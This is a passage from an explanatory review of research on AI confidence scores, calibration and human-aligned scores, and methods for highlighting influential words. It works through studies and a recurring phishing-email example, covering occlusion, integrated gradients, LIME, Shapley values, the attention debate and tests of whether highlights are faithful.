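In some later experiments, the score strongly influenced decisions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. When the AI was right, a high confidence score nearly tripled the odds that the participant was right too. For people who saw a general summary of the model, the fitted rate of correct decisions was 49% at low confidence and 73% at high confidence. The confidence score predicted people's accuracy better than the type of explanation did.

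This result does not show that the score helped people tell good advice from bad. In a yes-or-no decision with correct advice, being right is the same as agreeing with the AI, so someone who followed the AI whenever its score was high would do very well. Cau and Spano analysed wrong advice separately, but only where confidence was low, so their analysis leaves out errors the AI made with high confidence. Every participant saw a score, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves, since people may find an application easy for the same reasons the AI does.

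Clinicians in another experiment reacted more clearly to low scores than to high ones. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with the AI's suggestions, and later with probability scores as well. Compared with suggestions alone, scores below 90% lowered their ratings of trust by 0.16 points and of agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. They also spent longer on these images. Scores of 90% or more had no significant effect on either rating, although Rezaeian et al. claim in their abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust.

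Diagnostic accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with the high scores. The researchers attribute this to over-reliance, but the evidence is weak. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, and the later stages also marked the suspected tumour on the image. Practice, tiredness or the markings could account for some of the differences.

Expert quiz players, by contrast, rarely mentioned the score. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced players competing in teams that each included two AI agents. For one type of question, a team chose its own answer, then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and written explanation before giving a final answer. One researcher noted the teams' stated reasons from recordings of the matches. When teams revised an answer, they followed agreement among the AI agents in 54.8% of decisions and their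 own knowledge in 35.0%. They cited a confidence score in 2.2%, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time.

The players had good reason to ignore the scores. When people and agents disagreed, using the agents' confidence to choose an answer worked little better than chance. On a question about the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. Different developers had built the agents, so equal scores from two agents did not necessarily mean the same thing.

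The different settings probably explain much of the contrast with Cau and Spano's findings. Their participants judged applications with one AI, while the quiz players could compare two agents, consult teammates and draw on years of practice. Gor and colleagues also counted only the reasons that players mentioned aloud, and a confidence score may influence people who never mention it.

### Scores that are too high or too low

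Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately miscalibrated an AI's confidence scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. The AI was 70% accurate for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
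|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People gained most from the AI with accurate confidence scores. Those with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed that its scores were too high, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that its scores were too low. Most of the others thought the scores were about right.

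A ten-point gap between an AI's confidence and its accuracy is hard to notice, even for someone who keeps count. Over 20 cases, an AI that claims 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time will get about 14 right instead of the expected 16. But an AI that is right 80% of the time will also get 14 or fewer right in about one in five sets of 20 cases. The gap in this experiment was about as large as the average overconfidence Michael and colleagues found in language models.

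In a second experiment with 126 other people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. They also gave feedback after each practice case and a summary at the end of practice. About three quarters of the participants with miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem, but they did not gain significantly more from the AI than the participants in the first experiment.

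The warning lowered participants' trust in the AI's answers as well as in its scores. In the overconfident group, average trust in the predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was as accurate as before. The participants followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. Ideally, they would have read a score of 80% as about 70% and otherwise used the advice as before. Correcting scores before people see them, for example by temperature scaling, may therefore be better than asking people to adjust for the error.

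### Uncertainty in written answers

Many AI assistants answer in prose without giving a score, so users have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared these judgements with the models' own confidence for several language models, using both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People's estimates had a much higher expected calibration error than the models' confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, the error came mainly from people overestimating the models' accuracy.

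The researchers call this difference the calibration gap. It means the models had useful information about their own accuracy that their standard explanations did not convey to readers.

A system can express some of this information in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on an AI's wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." expresses much the same doubt but was less effective. Words are also more open to interpretation than numbers. One clerk may take "not sure" to mean a 50% chance of being right, and another 80%. To check the calibration of a phrase, engineers must first decide which probability it stands for. Zhang and colleagues phrased confidence as "N times out of 10" because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

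Villavicencio and colleagues tested how detailed an uncertainty display should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had written an answer to each in advance, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. All of them had used language models before, and none worked in medicine.

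The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One group saw only the answer, and another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The step-level group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw uncertainty highlighting, which put a darker red background behind words with higher model uncertainty.

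| Display | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Uncertainty highlighting was meant to show people where to be careful, but it raised their agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI's answers were correct and from 51.7% to 57.3% when they were wrong, so the highlighting seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in general. Some participants used the colours to decide what to check, while others found them distracting. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy.

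The step-level display reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it followed links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw only the answer, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They didn't agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a check. This would be a poor substitute for outside checking, because the same model had written the answer, the arguments and the uncertainty scores.

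The score for the whole answer also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. It had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the AI.

The experiment can't show which level of detail is best, because the displays differed in other ways. The scores for the whole answer and for the steps came from the model's own statements, while the word scores came from token probabilities. Only the step-level group saw the arguments in a diagram. The researchers did not test whether any of the scores matched the model's accuracy, and they warn that such scores are often too high. Results could differ with a newer model or better scores, and people might gain more on questions closer to their own knowledge.

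Some participants complained that they did not understand where the uncertainty scores came from. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, includes work on explaining in sentences why a fact-checking system is uncertain. A filter with this ability might show the clerk an explanation that an email's deadline is typical of phishing but its sender's address belongs to the office's web host. The clerk would then know to check the account, which they would not learn from a score of 60% alone. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the filter's actual reasons for being uncertain.

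### Why calibration may not be enough

The city experiment suggests that accurate scores are useful. However, *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) cites earlier research in which people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated scores. The paper also proves that even perfectly calibrated scores can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions, which may explain those results.

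Their argument begins with the clerk's own first impression of each email, which the clerk has to combine with a calibrated score. If the clerk relied on the score alone, the best policy would simply be to delete every email whose score is above some cutoff.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then assume that a rational person's decisions are monotone. If the clerk would delete an email at a given level of suspicion and a given filter score, the clerk would also delete it if either were higher, all else being equal. Calibration does not guarantee that monotone decisions are the best ones. A score calibrated over all emails can still be wrong for those the clerk finds suspicious or those that look harmless, as it could be for the French emails. Within one of these groups, emails with higher scores can even be less likely to be phishing.

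The table gives an invented example with 200 emails. The score is the filter's probability that an email is phishing, so an email with a score of 40% would appear on the clerk's screen as "Legitimate, 60%".

| Clerk's first impression | Phishing score | Emails | Actually phishing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 40% | 30 | 24 | Delete |
| Harmless | 70% | 30 | 6 | Pass on |
| Suspicious | 40% | 70 | 16 | Pass on |
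| Suspicious | 70% | 70 | 64 | Delete |

The filter is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 emails scored at 40% are phishing, as are 70 of the 100 scored at 70%. The clerk's impression is informative too, because phishing makes up 57% of the suspicious-looking emails and 50% of the harmless-looking ones. But among the harmless-looking emails, those scored at 70% are less likely to be phishing than those scored at 40%. The ones at 70% are mostly real notices from a web host that the clerk recognises, and they score high because they contain a deadline. The ones at 40% are mostly calm messages from fraudsters posing as colleagues, which fool the clerk and contain little that raises the score.

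The best actions would give 166 correct decisions out of 200. But a clerk following a monotone policy who deletes harmless-looking emails with a score of 40% must also delete the emails in every other row, which gives only 110 correct decisions. The best monotone policy is to delete an email only when it looks suspicious and has a score of 70%. This gives 148 correct decisions, 18 fewer than the best actions.

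Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many cases like this. A better filter would not necessarily solve the problem. Even if the score were the exact probability of phishing given the filter's input, the clerk's impression could still depend on facts outside that input, and a monotone policy could still be suboptimal.

The proof depends on a particular meaning of "rational". A clerk who had seen the table would have good reason to delete the harmless-looking emails at 40% and pass on those at 70%. But people do not have such a table, and they are unlikely to discover on their own that a higher score sometimes means less danger.

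To fix this, the researchers propose a property they call human-alignment. Scores are perfectly aligned if the probability of phishing never falls when the clerk's suspicion, the filter's score or both increase. In that case, some monotone policy is as good as the best possible policy. Scores can also be slightly misaligned, in which case a number α limits both how far the probability can fall and the share of cases in which it can fall further. If each correct decision is worth 1 and each wrong one 0, the best monotone policy averages at most 2.5 × α less than the best possible policy. With α = 0.02, that is at most five fewer correct decisions in every 100.

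Engineers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which means calibrating the score within several groups at once, in this case the levels of the person's own confidence. In the example, the system would ask for the clerk's first impression and then adjust the score. Harmless-looking emails that scored 40% and 70% would score 80% and 20%, and suspicious ones would score 23% and 91%. A clerk who deleted everything above 50% would make all 166 correct decisions. The engineers would need enough labelled examples at every level of the clerk's confidence, including the rare ones.

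The method also relies on the clerk's first impressions staying comparable over time. If months of working with the filter made the clerk more suspicious in general, "suspicious" would no longer describe the same kind of email, and the engineers would have to recalibrate the scores. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studies how an AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves, in an experiment where 270 people predicted incomes.

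Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked their theory on 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people in the United States. The tasks were to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognise cities and predict incomes. In all four, people's confidence in an outcome rose more when the AI gave it a higher score, which supports the assumption that people respond to scores monotonically. People did better with the AI's help than without it on every task, but they outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, where the scores were best aligned. On the paintings, the AUROC for separating the two possible answers was 72.7% for people alone, 82.0% for people with advice and 86.7% for the AI. The tasks differed in many other respects, and the researchers say that showing that alignment improves decisions would require varying it within one task.

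*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of red and black cards. They could see only some of the pile, along with an AI's confidence score. The researchers controlled alignment by using the AI's score to decide what mix of red and black cards people saw. They found that the degree of alignment influenced how useful the AI was.

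*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also lets a learner find the best policy more efficiently. Using data from two studies with human participants, it shows that a learner who assumes perfect alignment can lose less while learning than one who does not, even if the scores are only partly aligned. In the clerk's case, the learner would need to find just one cutoff for each level of suspicion, instead of the right action for every combination of suspicion and score.

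## How word highlighting is computed and tested

The logistic filter that gave our email a score of 92% is easy to explain because it only adds up weights. Each word's weight is its contribution to the logit. Researchers call a set of such numbers, one for each part of the input, an attribution. If we delete "reply", the logit falls from 2.4 to 1.3 and the probability of phishing falls from 0.92 to 0.79. A display could colour "reply" darkest, followed by "today", "closes", "account" and "now". These colours differ from those in the opening example because this is a different filter.

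The contributions add up only if we measure them in logits. Deleting each of the five words on its own lowers the probability by 0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.02, or 0.37 in total. Deleting all five at once lowers it by 0.65, from 0.92 to 0.27. The logistic curve is nearly flat close to certainty, so deleting one word changes the probability little while the others remain.

A neural network usually has no single weight for a word. The effect of "reply" may depend on whether "today" is also in the email, so a developer must first decide what a word's "contribution" should mean.

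### Five definitions of a contribution

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, keeps the definition we have just used:

contribution of word i = f(email) − f(email without word i)

The method measures how far the model's score, f, falls when one word alone is deleted. It can miss words that have the same effect on the score. If a filter outputs 1 whenever an email contains "today" or "now", deleting either word from our email leaves the score at 1 because the other remains. Both words get a contribution of zero, although they are the only words that affect the filter's output.

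Gradient times input measures how sensitive the score is to small changes. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. The method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results for the word:

contribution of word i = sum over k of x_ik × ∂f/∂x_ik

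In the logistic filter, where a word counts as 1 if it is present, the result is the word's weight. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the method can fail in other models. Their example is a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, a small change has no effect on the output, so the method gives the input no credit, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

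Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information. For text they recommend embeddings made up entirely of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

contribution of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The number α is the position along the line, and a word's contribution is again the sum over its embedding. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and developers can check whether they used enough steps by comparing the total contribution with f(x) − f(x′). With our logistic filter and an empty email as the baseline, integrated gradients divides the whole 0.65 rise in probability among the words in proportion to their weights.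 "Reply" gets 0.21, compared with 0.13 under occlusion.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It estimates how the model behaves on texts similar to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Create many variants of the text by deleting random sets of words.
2. Run the model on each variant and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
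4. Fit an additive formula with at most K words to the scores by minimising the weighted squared errors.

The numbers in the fitted formula determine the highlights. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The highlights showed that the classifier relied on such words and would probably fail on messages from elsewhere.

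LIME's simple additive formula limits how well it can explain a model. If the model is far from additive even on similar texts, there may be no faithful formula of this kind, though a developer can measure how well the formula fits. The formula also cannot represent effects of word order, because it is based only on which words are present.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use them as a common standard for attribution under the name SHAP. Imagine adding the words to an empty email one by one, in every possible order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word arrives:

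φ_i = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

S ranges over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and n is the number of words in the email. The factor with the factorials is the share of orderings of the email's words where exactly the words in S come before word i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the contributions and a starting value add up to the model's score. Second, an absent word gets no credit. Third, if the model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before to every combination of other words, its credit does not fall. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first property and the third, which is called consistency.

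The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of words. Our five words have 32 subsets, but 30 words have more than a billion, so programs use only a sample of the subsets. One such program, Kernel SHAP, fits an additive formula as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approximate the Shapley values.

### One rule, several answers

Suppose a filter outputs 1 if an email contains both "reply" and "today", and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for our email. Deleting either word lowers the score to 0, so occlusion gives each word a credit of 1. The credits add up to 2, although the score is only 1 higher with both words than with neither.

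The Shapley values average each word's contribution over two orders. If "reply" is added first, it adds 0 and "today" then adds 1. If "today" is added first, it adds 0 and "reply" then adds 1. Each word therefore averages 0.5. The arithmetic is correct for both methods, but occlusion measures how much the score depends on each word while the other is present, whereas Shapley values divide a total between the words.

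Gradient methods also depend on what the filter computes for a word that is only partly present. Let r and t stand for the two words, with 0 for absent and 1 for present. A network could implement the rule as r × t or as r × t³. Both give the same output for every real email, because 0 and 1 do not change when cubed. But integrated gradients follows a line through values such as 0.5, where the two versions differ, so the credit it assigns to each word depends on which version the network uses.

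| Method | Credit for "reply" | Credit for "today" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, for r × t | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, for r × t | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, for r × t³ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| LIME, all variants weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, weight divided by four for each deleted word | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values, empty email as baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
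| Shapley values, baseline email containing "today" | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

The LIME rows apply when the program tries all four combinations of the two words. Giving more weight to variants close to the original moves its results from the Shapley values towards the occlusion values.

If the display gave its darkest colour to the highest number, credits of 1 and 1 would look the same on screen as 0.5 and 0.5. The two methods would look different if the filter also used other words, for example by adding 0.7 to the score whenever "closes" appears. Occlusion would still credit "reply" and "today" with 1 each, so "closes" would get the palest colour. Shapley values would credit "reply" and "today" with 0.5 each and "closes" with 0.7, so "closes" would get the darkest.

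The last row of the table shows why someone has to choose a baseline. Both words are new if we compare our email with an empty one, but only "reply" explains the higher score if we compare it with an ordinary message that already contains "today". The choice affects additive models too. In a linear model with the average email as the baseline, a word's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in this email and its average value. If a greeting has a weight of −0.8 and appears in 75% of emails, an email without one gets −0.8 × (0 − 0.75) = +0.6 towards phishing, but the display has no word to colour for it.

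Because words tend to occur together, Shapley values depend on how the average over real emails is taken. Suppose 10% of an office's emails contain both "reply" and "today", 40% contain only "today", and the rest contain neither. One way to calculate the score with only "reply" known is to insert the word into randomly chosen emails and average their scores. This gives Shapley values of 0.65 for "reply" and 0.25 for "today". Another way is to average over only the emails that already contain "reply". These all contain "today" too, so the score with only "reply" known is 1, and the values become 0.85 and 0.05. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but often approximate it in the first. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only if the features are independent.

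Attribution methods sometimes disagree with no obvious reason to prefer one answer. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input of 1, which limits the output, while Shapley values assign half to each input. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

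Disagreement is also common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier research that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners reported such disagreements in their daily work. LIME can also explain the same prediction differently each time it is run, since it draws its variants at random. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in its explanations.

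*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods produce more similar highlights for them. Developers would then not have to choose between conflicting highlights, but agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is faithful. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the choices behind each attribution, including the baseline and how the method represents a missing word, which the clerk wouldn't see in the coloured email.

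### The dispute over attention

Some networks have an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to combine the words' internal representations into one. Colouring words by their attention weights requires no extra computation, and many researchers have presented such displays as explanations.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights can serve as explanations. Most of their experiments used a recurrent network that read each text word by word in both directions. They first compared the attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, using a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. On film reviews, the weights had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out scores. Gradients and leave-one-out scores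 generally correlated much more strongly with each other.

They then shuffled the attention weights among the words without changing anything else. The predictions often barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. Finally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention was concentrated on "waste", but the prediction stayed the same with alternative weights that highlighted words such as "was".

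Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent network causes the problem. By the time it applies attention, the representation at "was" may already contain information from "waste" and the rest of the review. In a simpler network that did not mix words before applying attention, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.65 on the same reviews. Recurrent networks did not always have the problem either. When the task was to find hospital records of patients with diabetes, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the predictions.

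In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result. The existence of these weights does not show that a trained network would ever produce them.

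Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention was needed by giving every word the same weight. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1. For sorting news articles into world and business news, the score was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights. They concluded that such tasks cannot settle whether attention explains predictions, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. On some diabetes records it varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

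To make the search fairer, they trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, this adversarial network had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its attention was very different. A working network can therefore produce alternative explanations of this kind, as Jain and Wallace had claimed.

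In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights were useful in a different model. They built a simple model that processed each word without its neighbours, and imposed attention weights from different sources on it.

| Source of the word weights | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
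| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Adversarial network | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original attention helped the simple model more than the weights it had learned itself, and the adversarial attention was much less useful. In a task on types of anaemia, however, the original and adversarial attention did equally well.

These results show that the original attention picked out words that are informative for the task, but not that the network relied on those words for a particular prediction, which is what a clerk would take the highlighting to mean. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention, but that attention could still serve as a plausible one.

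*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful word scores should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. Using those methods seems better in practice, although they have the problems described above. Both sides of the debate experimented mainly with recurrent networks that had one attention layer. Modern language models have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, so a developer must also decide which ones to display or how to combine them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the debate to end soon.

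### Testing whether highlights are faithful

One test deletes the highlighted words and measures how far the score falls, which is called comprehensiveness. If the display highlights "reply" and "today", deleting both from our email lowers the logistic filter's probability from 0.92 to 0.60, a drop of 0.32. Another test, called sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words and again measures the drop. "Reply" and "today" alone give 0.73, a drop of 0.19 from the full email. Good highlights should produce a large drop when deleted and a small one when kept alone. *ERASER* (2019) collects seven datasets for evaluating highlights, in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement between the highlights and those passages measures plausibility.

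Each test can miss errors that the other catches. If the display highlights only "reply" for the filter that requires both "reply" and "today", deleting that word lowers the score from 1 to 0, a perfect result. But keeping only "reply" also gives 0, which shows that the highlighting is incomplete. With a filter that requires either "today" or "now", highlighting only "today" in a message that contains both passes the second test but fails the first, because the score stays at 1 when "today" is deleted.

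Both tests also run the model on texts unlike those it learned from. "Reply today" is too short to resemble a typical email, and a longer message without its key words may be ungrammatical. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score can fall simply because the network has never seen such an input. The test then cannot show whether the explanation is bad or the model is reacting strangely to damaged text. The deletion test also favours occlusion, at least for single words, because occlusion selects the word whose deletion lowers the score most.

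A developer could exploit this weakness to get better scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes modifying a classifier so that it detects whether a text is complete or cut down and changes its output accordingly. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of gradient-based highlights from 0.15 to 0.61, and of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the F1 score. High scores in these tests are therefore weak evidence of good highlights if the developer has tuned the system to achieve them.

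Another kind of test replaces the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones and computes the highlights again. The filter's labels are then meaningless, so the highlights should change. If the display still highlights "today" and "now", it reflects something about the text, such as which words are rare, rather than what the filter learned.

A faulty program can pass this test. If it gave the darkest colour to the words with the smallest weights, its colours would still change after randomisation. A failure is only informative if the engineer compares many texts, because random weights will sometimes favour the same words as the trained ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, earlier studies showed that an adversary can also manipulate attributions, producing almost any result while barely changing the prediction.

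### Highlighting as part of the system

Some designers make the classifier depend on the highlights instead of explaining it afterwards. One component selects words from the email, and another assigns the label from those words alone. Jain and Wallace mention such designs as a promising alternative to ordinary attention, because they guarantee that the output comes from the selected words. However, the highlights may not show why the selector chose those words. A selector could learn to pass on a comma for every phishing email and a full stop for every legitimate one. The second component would then assign the correct labels from punctuation, but the selector would have made the actual decision.

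*What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) adds a selector to an existing classifier. The selector is a second network, the Explainer, which learns to produce a mask that gives each token a value between 0 and 1. The classifier itself stays unchanged. The system multiplies each token's embedding by its value, so a low value weakens the token without changing the embedding's direction. Training rewards the Explainer when the classifier still finds the right class from the masked input and becomes uncertain when the mask is inverted. It also rewards masks that cover a moderate share of the input in continuous stretches.

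The researchers tested the method on DNA sequences and left tests on ordinary text to future work. Their classifier assigned each sequence to one of four broad groups, such as bacteria or viruses, and to one of 1,878 narrower groups called genera.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, four groups | Accuracy, genera |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 69.9% |
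| Inverted mask | 46.7% | 5.7% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 40.9% |

The masks highlighted important parts of the sequences, but about two thirds of the mask values were above 0.5, so the Explainer left much of each sequence visible. The fall after rounding means that tokens with low values still contributed. A display that coloured only tokens above 0.5 would therefore leave out information the classifier had used.

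Berman and colleagues find the Explainer's continuous stretches easier to read than LIME's output, which scattered important tokens across the sequence. They did not test this with readers, and the Explainer's training favours continuous stretches. If the classifier relied on scattered tokens, LIME's output could be more faithful. The Explainer's practical advantage is speed. After nearly 16 hours of training, it produced masks for all 103,638 test sequences in 20 minutes, while LIME took an average of 26 seconds for each sequence and level of classification.

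Their classifier was built on a language model for DNA with 50 million parameters, far smaller than the models behind AI assistants. Assistants are also harder to explain because they produce a long series of outputs. If an assistant answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether our email is phishing, a developer can explain the logit of "yes" like any other class score. In a longer answer, each output token has its own attribution score for each prompt token. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation system and found that the German "und" depended mostly on "and" and "morgen" mostly on "morning". An answer of 200 tokens to a prompt of 1,000 tokens would give 200,000 such scores, which a developer would have to reduce somehow to one colour per word.

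Reasoning models make word highlighting even harder. If the model first writes that the deadline looks suspicious and then concludes "phishing", its conclusion may depend more on that written sentence than on the email. A method that explains only the last step could leave "today" almost uncoloured, even though that word led the model to write the sentence. The developer would have to trace the word's influence through the model's written reasoning.

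### The same colours with another meaning

Coloured words in an assistant's answer may instead show uncertainty. Suppose the assistant tells the clerk, "This is phishing; the sender's company closed in 2019", and the display colours "2019" dark red. This means that the model gave the date a low probability when it wrote it, so the clerk should check the date before relying on it. Dark red on "today" in the email itself would mean that the word strongly influenced the label.

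Uncertainty highlighting uses only the token probabilities, which depend on the wording as well as the facts. Relevance highlighting requires a particular output to explain and usually a baseline.

Without a legend, the clerk could easily mistake "2019" for the strongest evidence of fraud. This confusion may be one reason why uncertainty highlighting made people agree with the AI more often in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, although that experiment was not designed to test this.

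## What readers infer from highlighted words

A clerk who knows that the colours show relevance can still read too much into them. Suppose that in a filter's training data, legitimate emails gave deadlines as dates, such as "14 March", while phishing emails used the word "today". The filter would learn a large weight for "today", and a faithful display would colour the word dark red. The colour means only that "today" raised the phishing score, but the clerk, who has heard that fraudsters invent deadlines, may conclude that the filter recognises urgency and will also catch an email that says "act within the hour". The filter may well miss that email, because it learned only about the word "today".

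The clerk might also assume that the uncoloured words made no difference. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used a model that added up the weights of all the words in a hotel review, but coloured only the ten words with the largest weights. Dozens of uncoloured words with small weights can together affect the prediction more than the coloured ones.

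Coloured words can also give the impression that the model understood the sentence. Lai and Tan's model ignored word order, so "clean, not noisy" and "noisy, not clean" would have received the same score. Highlighting sometimes corrects this impression. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes research by Springer and Whittaker on a system that judged the emotional tone of people's written experiences and highlighted words. Users thought well of the system at first but less so after using it, and were disappointed to find that it scored individual words and ignored the wider context.

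Forward simulation can show whether highlights teach people how a model works. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with photographs instead of text, asking 64 people whether a neural network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar ones and the network's results on them, and half of the participants also saw highlights marking which parts of those examples had influenced the network. Those who saw the highlights predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others and 50% for random guessing. The difference between the two groups was barely significant. The highlights led people to notice the marked features, but the researchers could not tell whether they also drew attention away from unmarked ones.

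### How readers judge the colours

In these examples, readers see the colours correctly but draw the wrong conclusions. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that readers do not reliably see the colours correctly either. They showed 50 people 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red, and told them that a model had judged whether each sentence was positive or negative. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

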